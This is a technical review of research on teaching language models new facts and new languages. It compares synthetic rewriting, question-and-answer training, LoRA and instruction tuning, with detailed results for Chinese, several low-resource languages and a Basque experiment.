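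Without training on the EntiGraph text, the model scored 60.4% when it could retrieve passages from the documents. Training on that text therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave, and the two together reached 62.6%. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, training on articles made the models worse at using retrieved passages. Mistral's score with retrieval fell from 87.5% to 81.0%.

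### Why rewriting helps

EntiGraph adds no outside facts to the documents. Yang and colleagues explain its benefit with a simple model in which a document is a network of $V$ entities and training memorizes only the links that the text states. If a text links A to B and B to C, a model trained on it misses the link from A to C. Each generated text takes two entities at random. If the document connects them through a chain, the new text states the link from the starting entity to every other entity on the chain. After $t$ generated texts, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

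$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{k}{V(V-1)}$$

$p$ is the share of links in the original text, and $C$ is the further share that a reader could work out from it. For a given link, $k$ is the number of entity pairs whose selection would reveal it. $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links with that value of $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one generated text reveals such a link.

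With 100 entities, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. Within 200 texts, a link that 50 of those pairs would reveal has a 64% chance of appearing, while a link that only one pair would reveal has a 2% chance and needs about 10,000 texts to reach 64%. Returns diminish because the easy links appear early and the rest take far more text. The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, although a formula this flexible could fit many curves. It also implies a ceiling on accuracy, because rewriting can't supply facts that the documents neither state nor imply.

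### The same amount of text with more variety

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of generated text, using about four billion words of each. In the paper's own method, Active Reading, a model writes its own study material. It proposes ways to study a particular document, such as arranging its events on a timeline or connecting a new fact to a familiar one, and then applies each of them to the document. Llama 3.1 8B was trained for 20,000 steps on each kind of text. The tests were obscure trivia questions with answers in Wikipedia, and questions that required finding information in companies' financial filings.

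| Training text | Wikipedia trivia | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the right documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Changing the text while keeping the length of training fixed quadrupled accuracy on the trivia questions. Without access to the articles, the trained model did nearly as well as the untrained model did when given them. As the amount of text grew, paraphrasing stopped helping early, and results with questions and answers also leveled off. Results with Active Reading were still improving at four billion words.

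These Wikipedia articles were almost certainly in Llama's pretraining data, so part of the gain may come from making facts the model had already partly learned easier to produce. The gains were also smaller where the questions required reasoning. On the full set of finance questions, which includes calculations, Active Reading reached 26.8%, compared with 44.4% when the documents were in the prompt.

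Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *SPA* using seven fixed prompts to have a model explain a text's key concepts, work out its implications, turn it into a discussion between two readers, and so on. They expanded 200 short Wikipedia passages about 4,000-fold, to 120 million tokens, and trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the expanded text. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost exactly what the original model scored with the passages in its prompt.

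Plain paraphrasing can work, though, since it reached 86.9% in the same test. The passages were short, and each answer was a phrase from the passage. Paraphrasing may be enough for such facts but fall behind when a question requires connecting distant parts of a long document.

Tang and colleagues also measured variety directly by compressing the generated text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The table shows how many times smaller the text became, so a lower number means more variety.

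| Kind of generated text | Compression ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL (a generator trained by reinforcement learning) | 19.2 | 74.2% |
| Questions and answers | 9.0 | 89.6% |
| Paraphrases | 5.1 | 86.9% |
| The seven prompts | 4.4 | 91.3% |
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 90.3% |

SEAL rewards its generator for producing text that improves the trained model's test score. It did best with small amounts of text, but its output became so repetitive that adding more stopped helping. But variety of wording isn't the only thing that matters, because the model learned more from the questions and answers than from the paraphrases, even though the questions and answers were more repetitive.

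The kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. At 22 million tokens, the best single prompt gave 85.5% and all seven gave 87.7%, but a pair of prompts, one for implications and one for questions requiring critical thinking, gave 88.2%. On the longer documents that Yang and colleagues used, this pair did slightly worse than the full set, 51.5% against 52.3%.

More text helped as well. Tang and colleagues expanded those longer documents with a cheaper writing model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained Llama 3 8B on the results:

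| Generated text | 27 million tokens | 455 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 47.5% | 52.3% |
| The seven prompts | 52.3% | 57.0% |

Using 17 times as much text added just under five points in both rows, as did using more varied text in both columns. The quality of the writing model mattered about as much. Questions and answers from GPT-4 Turbo gave 53.0% at the smaller size, 5.5 points more than those from gpt-oss-120b. Comparisons between methods that used different writing models are therefore hard to interpret, including the narrow lead of the seven prompts over EntiGraph's 56.2%.

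### Questions against articles

Zhao and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 passes on 259 Wikipedia articles about recent weather and sports, but it then answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. To test whether the article format caused this, they put the same facts into several formats, with about 10,000 characters of training text per fact in each format. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles even when the test was to fill in a missing sentence in a Wikipedia-style article, so familiarity with the test format can't be the whole explanation.

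The training method is probably part of the difference. Accuracy was generally higher when the training and test formats matched, and examples of reasoning were the best preparation for reasoning questions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may mix up learning facts with learning task-specific patterns, such as the expected form of an answer. A rise in test scores after question-and-answer training can reflect both.

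The order of the training data may matter too. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that training on questions and answers before documents works better than the usual reverse order. It proposes that the model first learns how people will ask for knowledge, then stores the documents' content in a way that suits those questions.

None of this requires the fine-tuning loss. Yang and colleagues generated 28 million tokens of questions and answers about their documents and trained on them with their continued pretraining procedure. They call the resulting model "QA SFT", after supervised fine-tuning, but the difference was in the format of the text. Its accuracy rose steeply, and EntiGraph needed much more text to reach a similar level. But the questions cost over $5,000 to generate, because the model writing them had to process a long document for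 each short output.

### Teaching facts by fine-tuning alone

*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite case by putting varied statements of facts into fine-tuning examples. Ovadia and Brief had also worked on the 2023 comparison with retrieval, which concluded that instruction tuning alone was not a viable way to add knowledge. This time they had a model extract every fact it could find in a document, remove duplicates, and write five paraphrases of each. A template then turned each paraphrase into a training example. The prompt might be "Tell me a fact about" followed by a company's name, and the answer was the paraphrase.

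They tested this on documents about 23 invented companies, which no model could have seen before, and on Wikipedia articles about obscure subjects. The questions were open-ended, so the models couldn't guess from a list of options. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Continued pretraining on the documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
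| Continued pretraining on 100 paraphrases of each document | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| Continued pretraining on EntiGraph text | 53.5% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrased facts | 81.8% | 76.8% |

Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model new facts well enough for it to answer questions it hasn't trained on, which the experiments in the previous section mostly left open. Extracting the facts one by one may have helped because every example named its subject and stated one fact clearly, with little else to predict. More text doesn't explain the result, since Ovadia and colleagues describe EntiGraph as the method that needs very large amounts. Nor does the number of paraphrases, since accuracy leveled off at about three per fact, while 100 paraphrases of whole documents worked poorly.

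The training examples were also much closer to plain text than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. A prompt such as "Tell me a fact about [company]" contains almost no information, so the model learns nearly everything from the answer, which is an ordinary sentence. Continued pretraining on the answers alone might work about as well, but Ovadia and colleagues did not try this.

Their comparison also put continued pretraining at a disadvantage. They trained the continued-pretraining models on the documents first and on general instructions afterwards, while the fine-tuned model learned the facts and general instructions together. The EntiGraph model knew the companies considerably better before its instruction training than after it, so some of the gap between 53.5% and 81.8% may come from the order of training.

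### Questions inside the pretraining text

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) combined the two formats. They fine-tuned a 7B Mistral model to write questions and answers about any text it receives, using existing datasets that pair passages with tasks. This model added about five pairs to each text in a collection of biomedical abstracts or financial news. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the texts and pairs together, applying the pretraining loss to every token. The training data also included general instructions unrelated to either field.

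| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions and plain domain text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| General instructions and domain text with questions, one text per example | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| General instructions and domain text with questions, several texts per example | 61.3 | 74.7 |

The scores are averages over five tasks per field. With the full method, the 8B model beat Llama 3 70B in finance (71.9) and came close to it in biomedicine (63.9). Adding questions to the text raised the averages by 2.9 and 2.7 points over plain domain text, with the same number of training tokens.

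The model trained only on general instructions did at least as well as the model also trained on plain biomedical or financial text, so the plain text apparently contributed nothing measurable to these averages. This seems to count against the conclusion Cheng and colleagues draw from the third row, that removing the domain text removes the source of domain knowledge. Adding questions to each text separately didn't help either. The gain appeared only when each training example combined several texts with similar kinds of questions, which resembles the test format, where a few solved examples come before the real question.

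The improvement seems to come more from practice at tasks than from new knowledge. Many of the tasks supply the text the model needs, as when it labels the sentiment of a financial post. On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, the biomedical test that depends most on remembered facts, the model did best with no domain training, scoring 40.6% against 38.0% with the full method and 35.5% with plain domain text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that questions make domain training more useful for tasks, but it gives little reason to think they add domain knowledge.

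### The number of weights trained

Zhao and colleagues used LoRA throughout, while Yang and colleagues trained all the weights. This choice alone could cause a difference between their results.

The lookup-table model from the previous section suggests why the choice might matter. In that model, one training step on a new fact changes a weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

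This change has rank one, so it responds to only one direction in the input, the vector for the new name. Storing $N$ unrelated facts in the matrix can require a change of rank $N$. LoRA's correction has rank at most $r$, so with $r = 16$ all the new facts have to share 16 directions. The limit is looser in practice, because a real model has many matrices to store facts in and many facts are related.

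In the experiments by Biderman and colleagues, the changes that full training made to the weight matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than the usual LoRA settings allow, which may explain why LoRA learned less. LoRA fell furthest behind in long training on plain program code. On the smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA with a high rank came close to full training. LoRA seems to be an adequate substitute for full training when there is little to learn, but it may limit a model that has a lot to learn.

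Capacity might also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training text and number of passes in proportion. This is only a guess, because they did not repeat the experiment while training all the weights. The learning rate is another possible cause. Lin and colleagues saw a similar decline when they added study material for other Wikipedia articles, up to 16 times as many as the test questions covered. They then raised the learning rate from 0.00001, which is typical for fine-tuning, to 0.0003, which is typical for pretraining, and mixed in much more general text. With both changes, the model recovered its earlier accuracy, although it spent no more steps on the articles that the questions covered. At least in this case, the usual fine-tuning settings caused the apparent limit on how many facts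 fine-tuning can teach.

### What remains for the training method to explain

None of these studies trained a model twice on the same varied text, once with the loss on every token and once with the prompts masked, but indirect evidence suggests that masking has a small effect. When Shi and colleagues included the prompts in the loss, their average score rose by 2.4 points, while Lin and colleagues gained 47 points on trivia by changing only the text. Varied text is the best-supported explanation for how many facts a model learns, and putting some of that text in question form helps further. Adding more text helps mainly when it presents the facts in new ways.

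These experiments were also all in English. A model that barely knows Basque has to learn the vocabulary and grammar too, and 265 documents contain only a small part of both, however many times another model rewrites the documents. The rewriting also requires a model that writes the target language well, which is harder to find when that language has little digital text.

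## How far can instruction data alone take a model in a new language?

With enough examples, instruction data alone can teach a model to write fairly fluently in a language that barely appeared in its pretraining data, but it improves comprehension and knowledge in that language much less. The main early evidence comes from Chinese, where a mostly English model trained on nearly a million instruction examples performed almost as well as one that also had continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens. Most models that succeeded in many languages at once, such as the Aya models, started from base models already trained on those languages.

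### An early test in Chinese

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, asked how much Chinese text a model needs before instruction tuning. They started from the 7B version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on about one trillion mostly English tokens. They gave it up to half a billion tokens of Chinese text themselves. For larger amounts, they used two models that other developers had already built from LLaMA:

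- Chinese LLaMA, with 30 billion tokens of Chinese. Its developers trained it with LoRA and added about 18,000 Chinese tokens to its vocabulary.
- Open Chinese LLaMA, with 100 billion tokens, including some of LLaMA's original English text and program code.

They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000, 5,000 or 950,000 Chinese requests and answers, and tested it on 453 tasks such as summarizing, answering factual questions and writing poetry. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0 to 3 points each for accuracy, fluency, informativeness, logic and harmlessness.

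| Continued pretraining | Average score, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Average score, 950,000 examples | Accuracy, 950,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 0.48 | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 billion tokens | 1.56 | 0.74 | 2.40 | 1.81 |
| 30 billion tokens (Chinese LLaMA) | 1.24 | 0.51 | 2.41 | 1.81 |
| 100 billion tokens (Open Chinese LLaMA) | 2.11 | 1.41 | 2.46 | 1.89 |

Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens turned a poor model into a usable one when fine-tuning used 1,000 instruction examples, but it added less than a tenth of a point when fine-tuning used 950,000.

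The researchers also gave the models standard Chinese exams, including C-Eval, which has 13,948 questions in 52 subjects. LLaMA, Chinese LLaMA and Open Chinese LLaMA scored about the same. Llama 2 7B and the 13B LLaMA scored higher than Open Chinese LLaMA on C-Eval without extra Chinese pretraining. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that up to 100 billion tokens of further text improve a model's writing but add little to its knowledge, and that adding more knowledge probably requires trillions of tokens or a larger model.

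### How well the conclusion holds up

The harmlessness scores inflate all the averages, because every model got nearly 3 points for harmlessness, including models whose answers were useless. Without harmlessness, the average scores with 1,000 examples are 0.79 for plain LLaMA and 1.89 for Open Chinese LLaMA, and with 950,000 examples they are 2.23 and 2.33. The gap still shrinks, from 1.10 points to 0.10, but the weak models look weaker than they do in the full averages.

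A more serious problem is that 950,000 examples contain a lot of Chinese. In *Bactrian-X*, Li, Koto and colleagues (2023) built a similar set of requests and answers in 52 languages, and found that examples averaged 593 LLaMA tokens in languages that LLaMA's pretraining did not cover. If the Chinese examples were about as long, 950,000 of them would total about 560 million tokens, slightly more than the largest amount of plain text that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used themselves. The "instruction data only" model may therefore have been trained on about as much Chinese as a small round of continued pretraining would provide. The experiment shows that the Chinese text can take the form of requests and answers, but it does not show that a small amount is enough.

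The study also doesn't show how many examples are enough. Plain LLaMA did no better with 5,000 examples than with 1,000 (its accuracy was 0.45), and the next size tested was 950,000.

The comparison with 30 billion tokens is weak evidence about the effect of training on plain text, because Chinese LLaMA also differed from the other models in its vocabulary and its use of LoRA, a method with which models tend to learn less in long training. The model trained on 100 billion tokens is a better comparison, although it too came from different developers who used different data.

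The grading may also hide differences. GPT-4's scores agreed well with human ratings in earlier work on this benchmark, but a fluency score of 2.8 leaves little room for improvement on a scale of 0 to 3. Accuracy had more room to improve, but the 100 billion tokens raised it by only 0.11 points.

LLaMA had probably seen some Chinese during pretraining. Its Wikipedia data covers 20 languages and Chinese is not one of them, but web pages often contain stray text in other languages. After only 1,000 instruction examples, the model could write partly coherent Chinese, which it could hardly have learned from those examples alone. A language missing from the base model's data would be a harder test of instruction data.

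The exams cover mostly general subjects such as physics, which LLaMA could have learned in English. They test little local knowledge, where Chinese text should help most. They may also have been too hard to reveal differences between the three 7B models. The evidence that a model can become fluent with little training in Chinese is therefore stronger than the evidence that further pretraining on Chinese text adds no knowledge.

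### New vocabulary and lost English

Adding Chinese tokens to a model's vocabulary lets it write Chinese with fewer tokens, but the model has to learn what each new token means. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA on the same half-billion tokens of Chinese with and without the added tokens. After training on 950,000 instruction examples, the average score was 2.28 with the larger vocabulary and 2.40 without it.

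They conclude that expanding the vocabulary is a poor choice even when training on tens of billions of tokens, but their evidence for this is weaker. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the model trained on half a billion tokens with the original vocabulary clearly beat Chinese LLaMA, which was trained on 30 billion tokens with a larger vocabulary. After 950,000 examples, the two performed equally well.

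Training on Chinese alone also damaged the model's English. The researchers measured perplexity on 200,000 samples in each language after continued pretraining:

| Continued pretraining | Chinese perplexity | English perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| About 5 million tokens | 8.7 | 15.6 |
| About 50 million tokens | 6.6 | 29.6 |
| About 0.5 billion tokens | 5.2 | 198.8 |
| 100 billion tokens, including English (Open Chinese LLaMA) | 3.9 | 15.0 |

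After the model was trained on half a billion tokens of Chinese, its English perplexity was more than 13 times as high as before. Open Chinese LLaMA was trained on 200 times as much text and kept its English almost intact, presumably because that text included English.

After 950,000 examples, the model with the badly damaged English still answered Chinese requests slightly better than plain LLaMA. If its Chinese answers drew on knowledge it had learned in English, most of that knowledge must have survived, and the damage was mainly to its ability to predict English text. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not report English perplexity after instruction tuning, so their results don't show whether 950,000 Chinese examples would do similar damage to a model's English.

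### Thirteen more languages

The same study fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 or 65,000 examples from Bactrian-X in each of 13 other languages, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language | Accuracy, 1,000 examples | Accuracy, 65,000 examples | Fluency, 1,000 examples | Fluency, 65,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.40 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.75 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 1.57 | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| Vietnamese | 0.11 | 1.36 | 0.62 | 2.60 |
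| Arabic | 0.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 2.50 |
| Telugu | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 1.74 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 2.38 |

Fluency rose much closer to the maximum than accuracy did. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues name Arabic, Indonesian and Vietnamese as the best performers and suggest that these languages appeared more often in LLaMA's pretraining data. But Swahili came second overall. The top three (Indonesian, Swahili and Vietnamese) are the only languages of the 13 written in the Latin alphabet, so the script may have mattered at least as much. LLaMA splits text in unfamiliar scripts into many small tokens, so it has to combine more of them to process the same text.

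These 13 experiments show that more instruction data helps, but they don't show that plain text is unnecessary, because none included a model with continued pretraining. The grades may be less reliable than the Chinese ones because GPT-4 judged answers in languages such as Telugu and Nepali.

Tests that don't depend on a judge give a less favorable picture. Li, Koto and colleagues trained LLaMA with LoRA on all 52 languages of Bactrian-X together, 3.4 million examples in total:

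| Test, averaged over its languages | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect from two options | 50.2% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Choosing the right ending for a story from two options | 57.0% | 58.9% | 57.9% | 62.1% |
| High-school exam questions with four options | 28.2% | 29.1% | 30.4% | 35.7% |

The 7B model still scored close to chance on two of the three tests. The 13B model gained more, including 5.3 points on the exams. A 13B model tuned only on English instructions gained almost nothing on the exams, so the multilingual examples taught the model more than how to answer exam questions. However, they may have improved its reading of the questions without adding any facts.

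The examples were also flawed. Li, Koto and colleagues used Google Translate to translate English requests and ChatGPT to write the answers. Native speakers rated most of the answers in Chinese, Arabic and Indonesian as satisfactory but many in Tamil and Burmese as poor, and adding more answers of that quality would not teach a model good Tamil or Burmese.

### The Aya models

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 13B model to follow instructions in 101 languages, about half of them low-resource. This doesn't show that instruction data alone can teach a model a new language, because all 101 were already in the trillion tokens used to pretrain the base model, Google's mT5. The developers chose mT5, already an old model, for its language coverage because fine-tuning works poorly in languages that the base model has not seen. For the same reason, they left out examples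 in Wolof, a West African language, that native speakers had written.

Üstün and colleagues compared Aya with other models on four kinds of tasks that were not in its fine-tuning data:

| Model | Base | Languages in fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bactrian-X | LLaMA 13B, mostly English | 52 | 47.3% |
| mT0x | mT5 13B, 101 languages | 101 | 65.8% |
| Aya | mT5 13B, 101 languages | 101 | 73.9% |

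Guessing would give about 46%, so the mostly English base still scored close to chance in this test after training on 3.4 million examples. Li, Koto and colleagues report higher scores for the same model on three of the tasks, so part of the gap probably comes from how each group ran the tests. The instruction data also differed greatly. Aya and mT0x share a base, and Aya scored 8 points higher because its data was better. Still, both models built on the multilingual base did much better than the one built on LLaMA.

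Even with such a base, Aya's factual knowledge was modest. It averaged 37.3% across 31 languages on a machine-translated multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%.

Later Aya models don't show what instruction data can do alone either, because their base models were already multilingual. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes the 8B Aya-23 as pretrained on a balanced multilingual corpus and then fine-tuned on 23 languages. Tiny Aya, a recent 3.35B family, has its own multilingual base model, which *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) used as its starting point. Although Tiny Aya supports more than 70 languages, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that it did much better in the languages with the most data than in those with medium or small amounts.

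### Recent attempts with little to build on

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied languages where newer base models are still very weak. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a combined set of 95,000 examples in seven languages, then tested the models on hard general-knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Language | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
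|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 11.1% | 18.7% | 8.7% | 24.8% |
| Nepali | 12.3% | 18.7% | 9.4% | 24.4% |
| Swahili | 4.1% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 19.9% |
| Zulu | 6.0% | 15.9% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| Wolof | 3.7% | 13.9% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Yoruba | 7.4% | 13.6% | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| Telugu | 5.0% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Average | 7.1% | 16.1% | 7.7% | 16.2% |

The averages more than doubled, but the questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives a little over 10%. Before training, the models scored below that, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gain must come from learning to pick an option. That could fully explain Qwen's results in Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu and Telugu, but its results in Marathi and Nepali are too high.

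The study's main subject was the loss function, and it gives indirect evidence about what the models learned. When a model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the standard fine-tuning loss pushes it toward that token with a strength of

$$W_{\text{standard}}(p) = 1-p$$

Li, Qiu and colleagues compared this with a loss that mostly ignores tokens the model finds unlikely:

$$W_{\text{alternative}}(p) = p\,(1-p)$$

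For a token with probability 0.5, the strength is 0.5 under the standard loss and 0.25 under the alternative. For a token with probability 0.01, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.0099, a hundredfold difference. The alternative therefore mainly reinforces tokens the model already considers fairly likely. It worked far better in mathematics, which the base models had trained on heavily. One Qwen model averaged 36.5% with the alternative and 22.7% with the standard loss. In the low-resource languages, the standard loss did better every time, averaging 16.1% against 11.5% for Llama and 16.2% against 13.3% for Qwen. If fine-tuning in Zulu or Wolof only brought out abilities the model already had, the alternative should have done at least as well. The models apparently had to learn tokens they would hardly ever have predicted, so fine-tuning was teaching them some of the language.

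Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, built language tutors for ten African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Zulu. They collected 194,792 dictionary entries and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn some of them into 37,695 tutoring conversations. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on these conversations, then trained the models further on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-5.2 scored the tutors on teaching, accuracy and naturalness. The average score rose from 58.5% to 69.9% for Llama and from 59.9% to 65.9% for Gemma.

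These tutors explain African languages to English speakers, in English. The task requires knowledge of words, grammar and customs, but not the ability to hold a conversation in Igbo. The test questions also came from the same dictionaries and templates as the training data. This probably explains why AfriqueLlama 8B, a Llama 3 class model with continued pretraining on African languages, scored only 33.4% as a tutor, far below ordinary Llama 3. Belay and colleagues attribute the low score to the mismatch between the model's training and English-language tutoring. The result is not good evidence that training on plain text in African languages is harmful.

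Instruction tuning can also give worse results than no further training. In *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and two other older models on Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Burmese and Thai. Fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions and training on plain text both nearly always did worse than showing the original model some solved examples, or translating the task into English and the answer back.

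The trained models more often gave answers outside the allowed set of labels, which Toukmaji and Flanigan attribute to catastrophic forgetting. But the models also became worse at predicting text in the target languages, which is odd after training on them. In the Chinese experiments, by contrast, perplexity fell steadily. The settings or the data may have been at fault, so the result shows how easily such training goes wrong more than it shows the limits of what training can do. Translation remains a sensible baseline when deciding whether to train at all.

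### Why fluency can come cheaply

Researchers who trace the computations inside multilingual models find that many concepts have much the same internal representation in different languages. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this work, the first few layers use much of their capacity to reassemble words that the tokenizer has split, and certain features in late layers control the language of the output. Researchers could make a model answer in a different language from the one in the prompt by changing those late features.

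The review also reports that shared concepts form even when English does not dominate the training data. A mostly English model may still lean on English, as Llama 3.1 does according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*

If languages share concepts within the model, a model that can discuss health care in English only needs to learn which Chinese words go with which concepts and how Chinese sentences are built to discuss it in Chinese. Common words and constructions occur in thousands of examples, so instruction data gives plenty of practice with them.

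Mixed-language answers fit this account. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found them in roughly 2–5% of the outputs of LLaMA models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. One answer about American health care began in Chinese, switched to English at "quality medicine service" and continued on the same subject. The model seems to have had a suitable concept but been more likely to produce the English word for it than the Chinese one. This might also explain why new vocabulary hurt performance, since a new Chinese token has no connection to any concept until training creates one.

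### Why a known fact may not surface

Facts are harder to transfer between languages because they depend on names, and most names are rare. To answer a question in Persian with a fact learned in English, a model has to recognize the Persian form of the name, retrieve the fact and write the answer in Persian. Suppose it knows 80% of a set of facts in English, recognizes 60% of the names and can write 70% of the answers. If these chances are independent, it will answer only 34% of the questions correctly, though its sentences may be fluent.

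Several studies support the view that models can hold facts they fail to recall in a given language. *PolyFact* (2026) summarizes earlier work that traced failures to two steps, mapping the prompt to shared concepts and turning those concepts into words in the target language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) put the English name of a person or place into prompts in other languages. The models then recalled more facts, and the correct answer ranked higher among the network's internal candidates, especially in later layers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) improved recall in every model it tested by trying a question in several languages. Neither method should have helped if the models lacked the facts altogether.

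Another possible obstacle is interference inside the network. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measured how much a model's representations of English facts on a topic overlap with its representation of the target language. Topics with more overlap generally had lower recall, though the strength of this correlation varied by language. Something else about the topics could cause both the overlap and the lower recall.

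The Persian experiment described earlier is better causal evidence, because its researchers controlled what the model read. They continued the pretraining of a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian and tested 500 facts, with four plausible wrong answers for each. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports how many of the facts that each model got right in English it also got right in Persian:

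| Persian text used for training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| No sentences that mention the fact's subject | 39.9% |
| No sentences that mention both subject and answer | 48.9% |
| Everything | 59.7% |
| A similar amount of text removed at random | 61.6% |

If 27.5% is roughly what a model can score by guessing, then without Persian text about the subjects, only about one in six of the remaining facts transferred from English. When the researchers put the subjects' names back in neutral sentences that contained no relevant facts, the score fell to 35.6%, perhaps because the model learned to associate the Persian names with those sentences.

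Transfer also depended on how often a subject appeared in English. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred, while the score was 46–51% for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions. This puts local knowledge at a disadvantage, because the Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the general ones. The model did no better than guessing on facts about the Persian-related subjects, and it mostly didn't know those facts in English either. This is a hard case because the model is small and the language has a different script, so larger models or closer languages may do better.

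Transfer into English can fail too. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes questions that a model answers correctly in the original language but incorrectly, though plausibly, in English translation. The model apparently recalls some local facts only in the language in which it learned them.

Instruction data could supply local facts directly, but sets like Bactrian-X are poorly suited to this because their requests are translated from English. Plain text by native speakers is a more natural source. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found such text essential in experiments on Basque.

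## What does plain text in the new language add when both are tested together?

Plain text mainly adds local knowledge and command of the language, which ordinary instruction data hardly supply. Instruction data mainly help a model use what it knows in conversation. In the closest thing to a direct test, researchers working on Basque trained versions of the same model with and without each kind of data.

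### The Basque experiment

In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues started from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

- Meta's base model
- the same base model after continued pretraining on Basque
- Meta's instruction-tuned model, whose tuning was mostly in English

They then trained these on combinations of three kinds of data:

- 4.3 million Basque documents, about 3.5 billion tokens
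- one million English requests and answers, about 350 million tokens
- Basque translations of such requests and answers, about 503 million tokens

The researchers trained each model for four passes over its data. They dropped combinations that would have repeated a model's earlier training, which left 17 new models. Meta's instruction-tuned model was the 18th.

By design, the instruction data contained almost no outside knowledge. Meta's instruction-tuned model wrote both the requests and the answers, because answers from a stronger model would have brought in that model's knowledge. The Basque-trained base model translated both into Basque, so even the Basque instructions depended on plain Basque text.

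The researchers gave the models 14 Basque benchmarks and also ran an "arena". Over 14 days, about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote their own requests, saw answers from two unnamed models, and chose the better one, for a total of 12,890 comparisons. A statistical model turned these choices into a strength $\theta$ for each language model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}, \qquad \text{score} = 1000 + 400\,\theta$$

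A model 300 points ahead wins 68% of comparisons under this formula. The same lead would mean 85% on the chess rating scale, which uses powers of ten instead of $e$.

### Text and instructions, apart and together

These are the results for Meta's instruction-tuned 8B model after further training on Basque text, Basque instructions, or both:

| Further training | Average of 14 Basque tests | Grammar | General knowledge | Local knowledge | Arena score |
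|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.8% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 45.0% | 722 |
| Basque instructions | 56.8% | 83.7% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 918 |
| Basque text | 62.7% | 92.7% | 73.9% | 66.3% | 942 |
| Both | 63.7% | 91.8% | 73.5% | 66.1% | 1,050 |

Basque text raised local knowledge scores by more than 21 points, with or without instructions, while Basque instructions did not raise them at all. The instructions did raise grammar scores by about 14 points, compared with 23 for the text.

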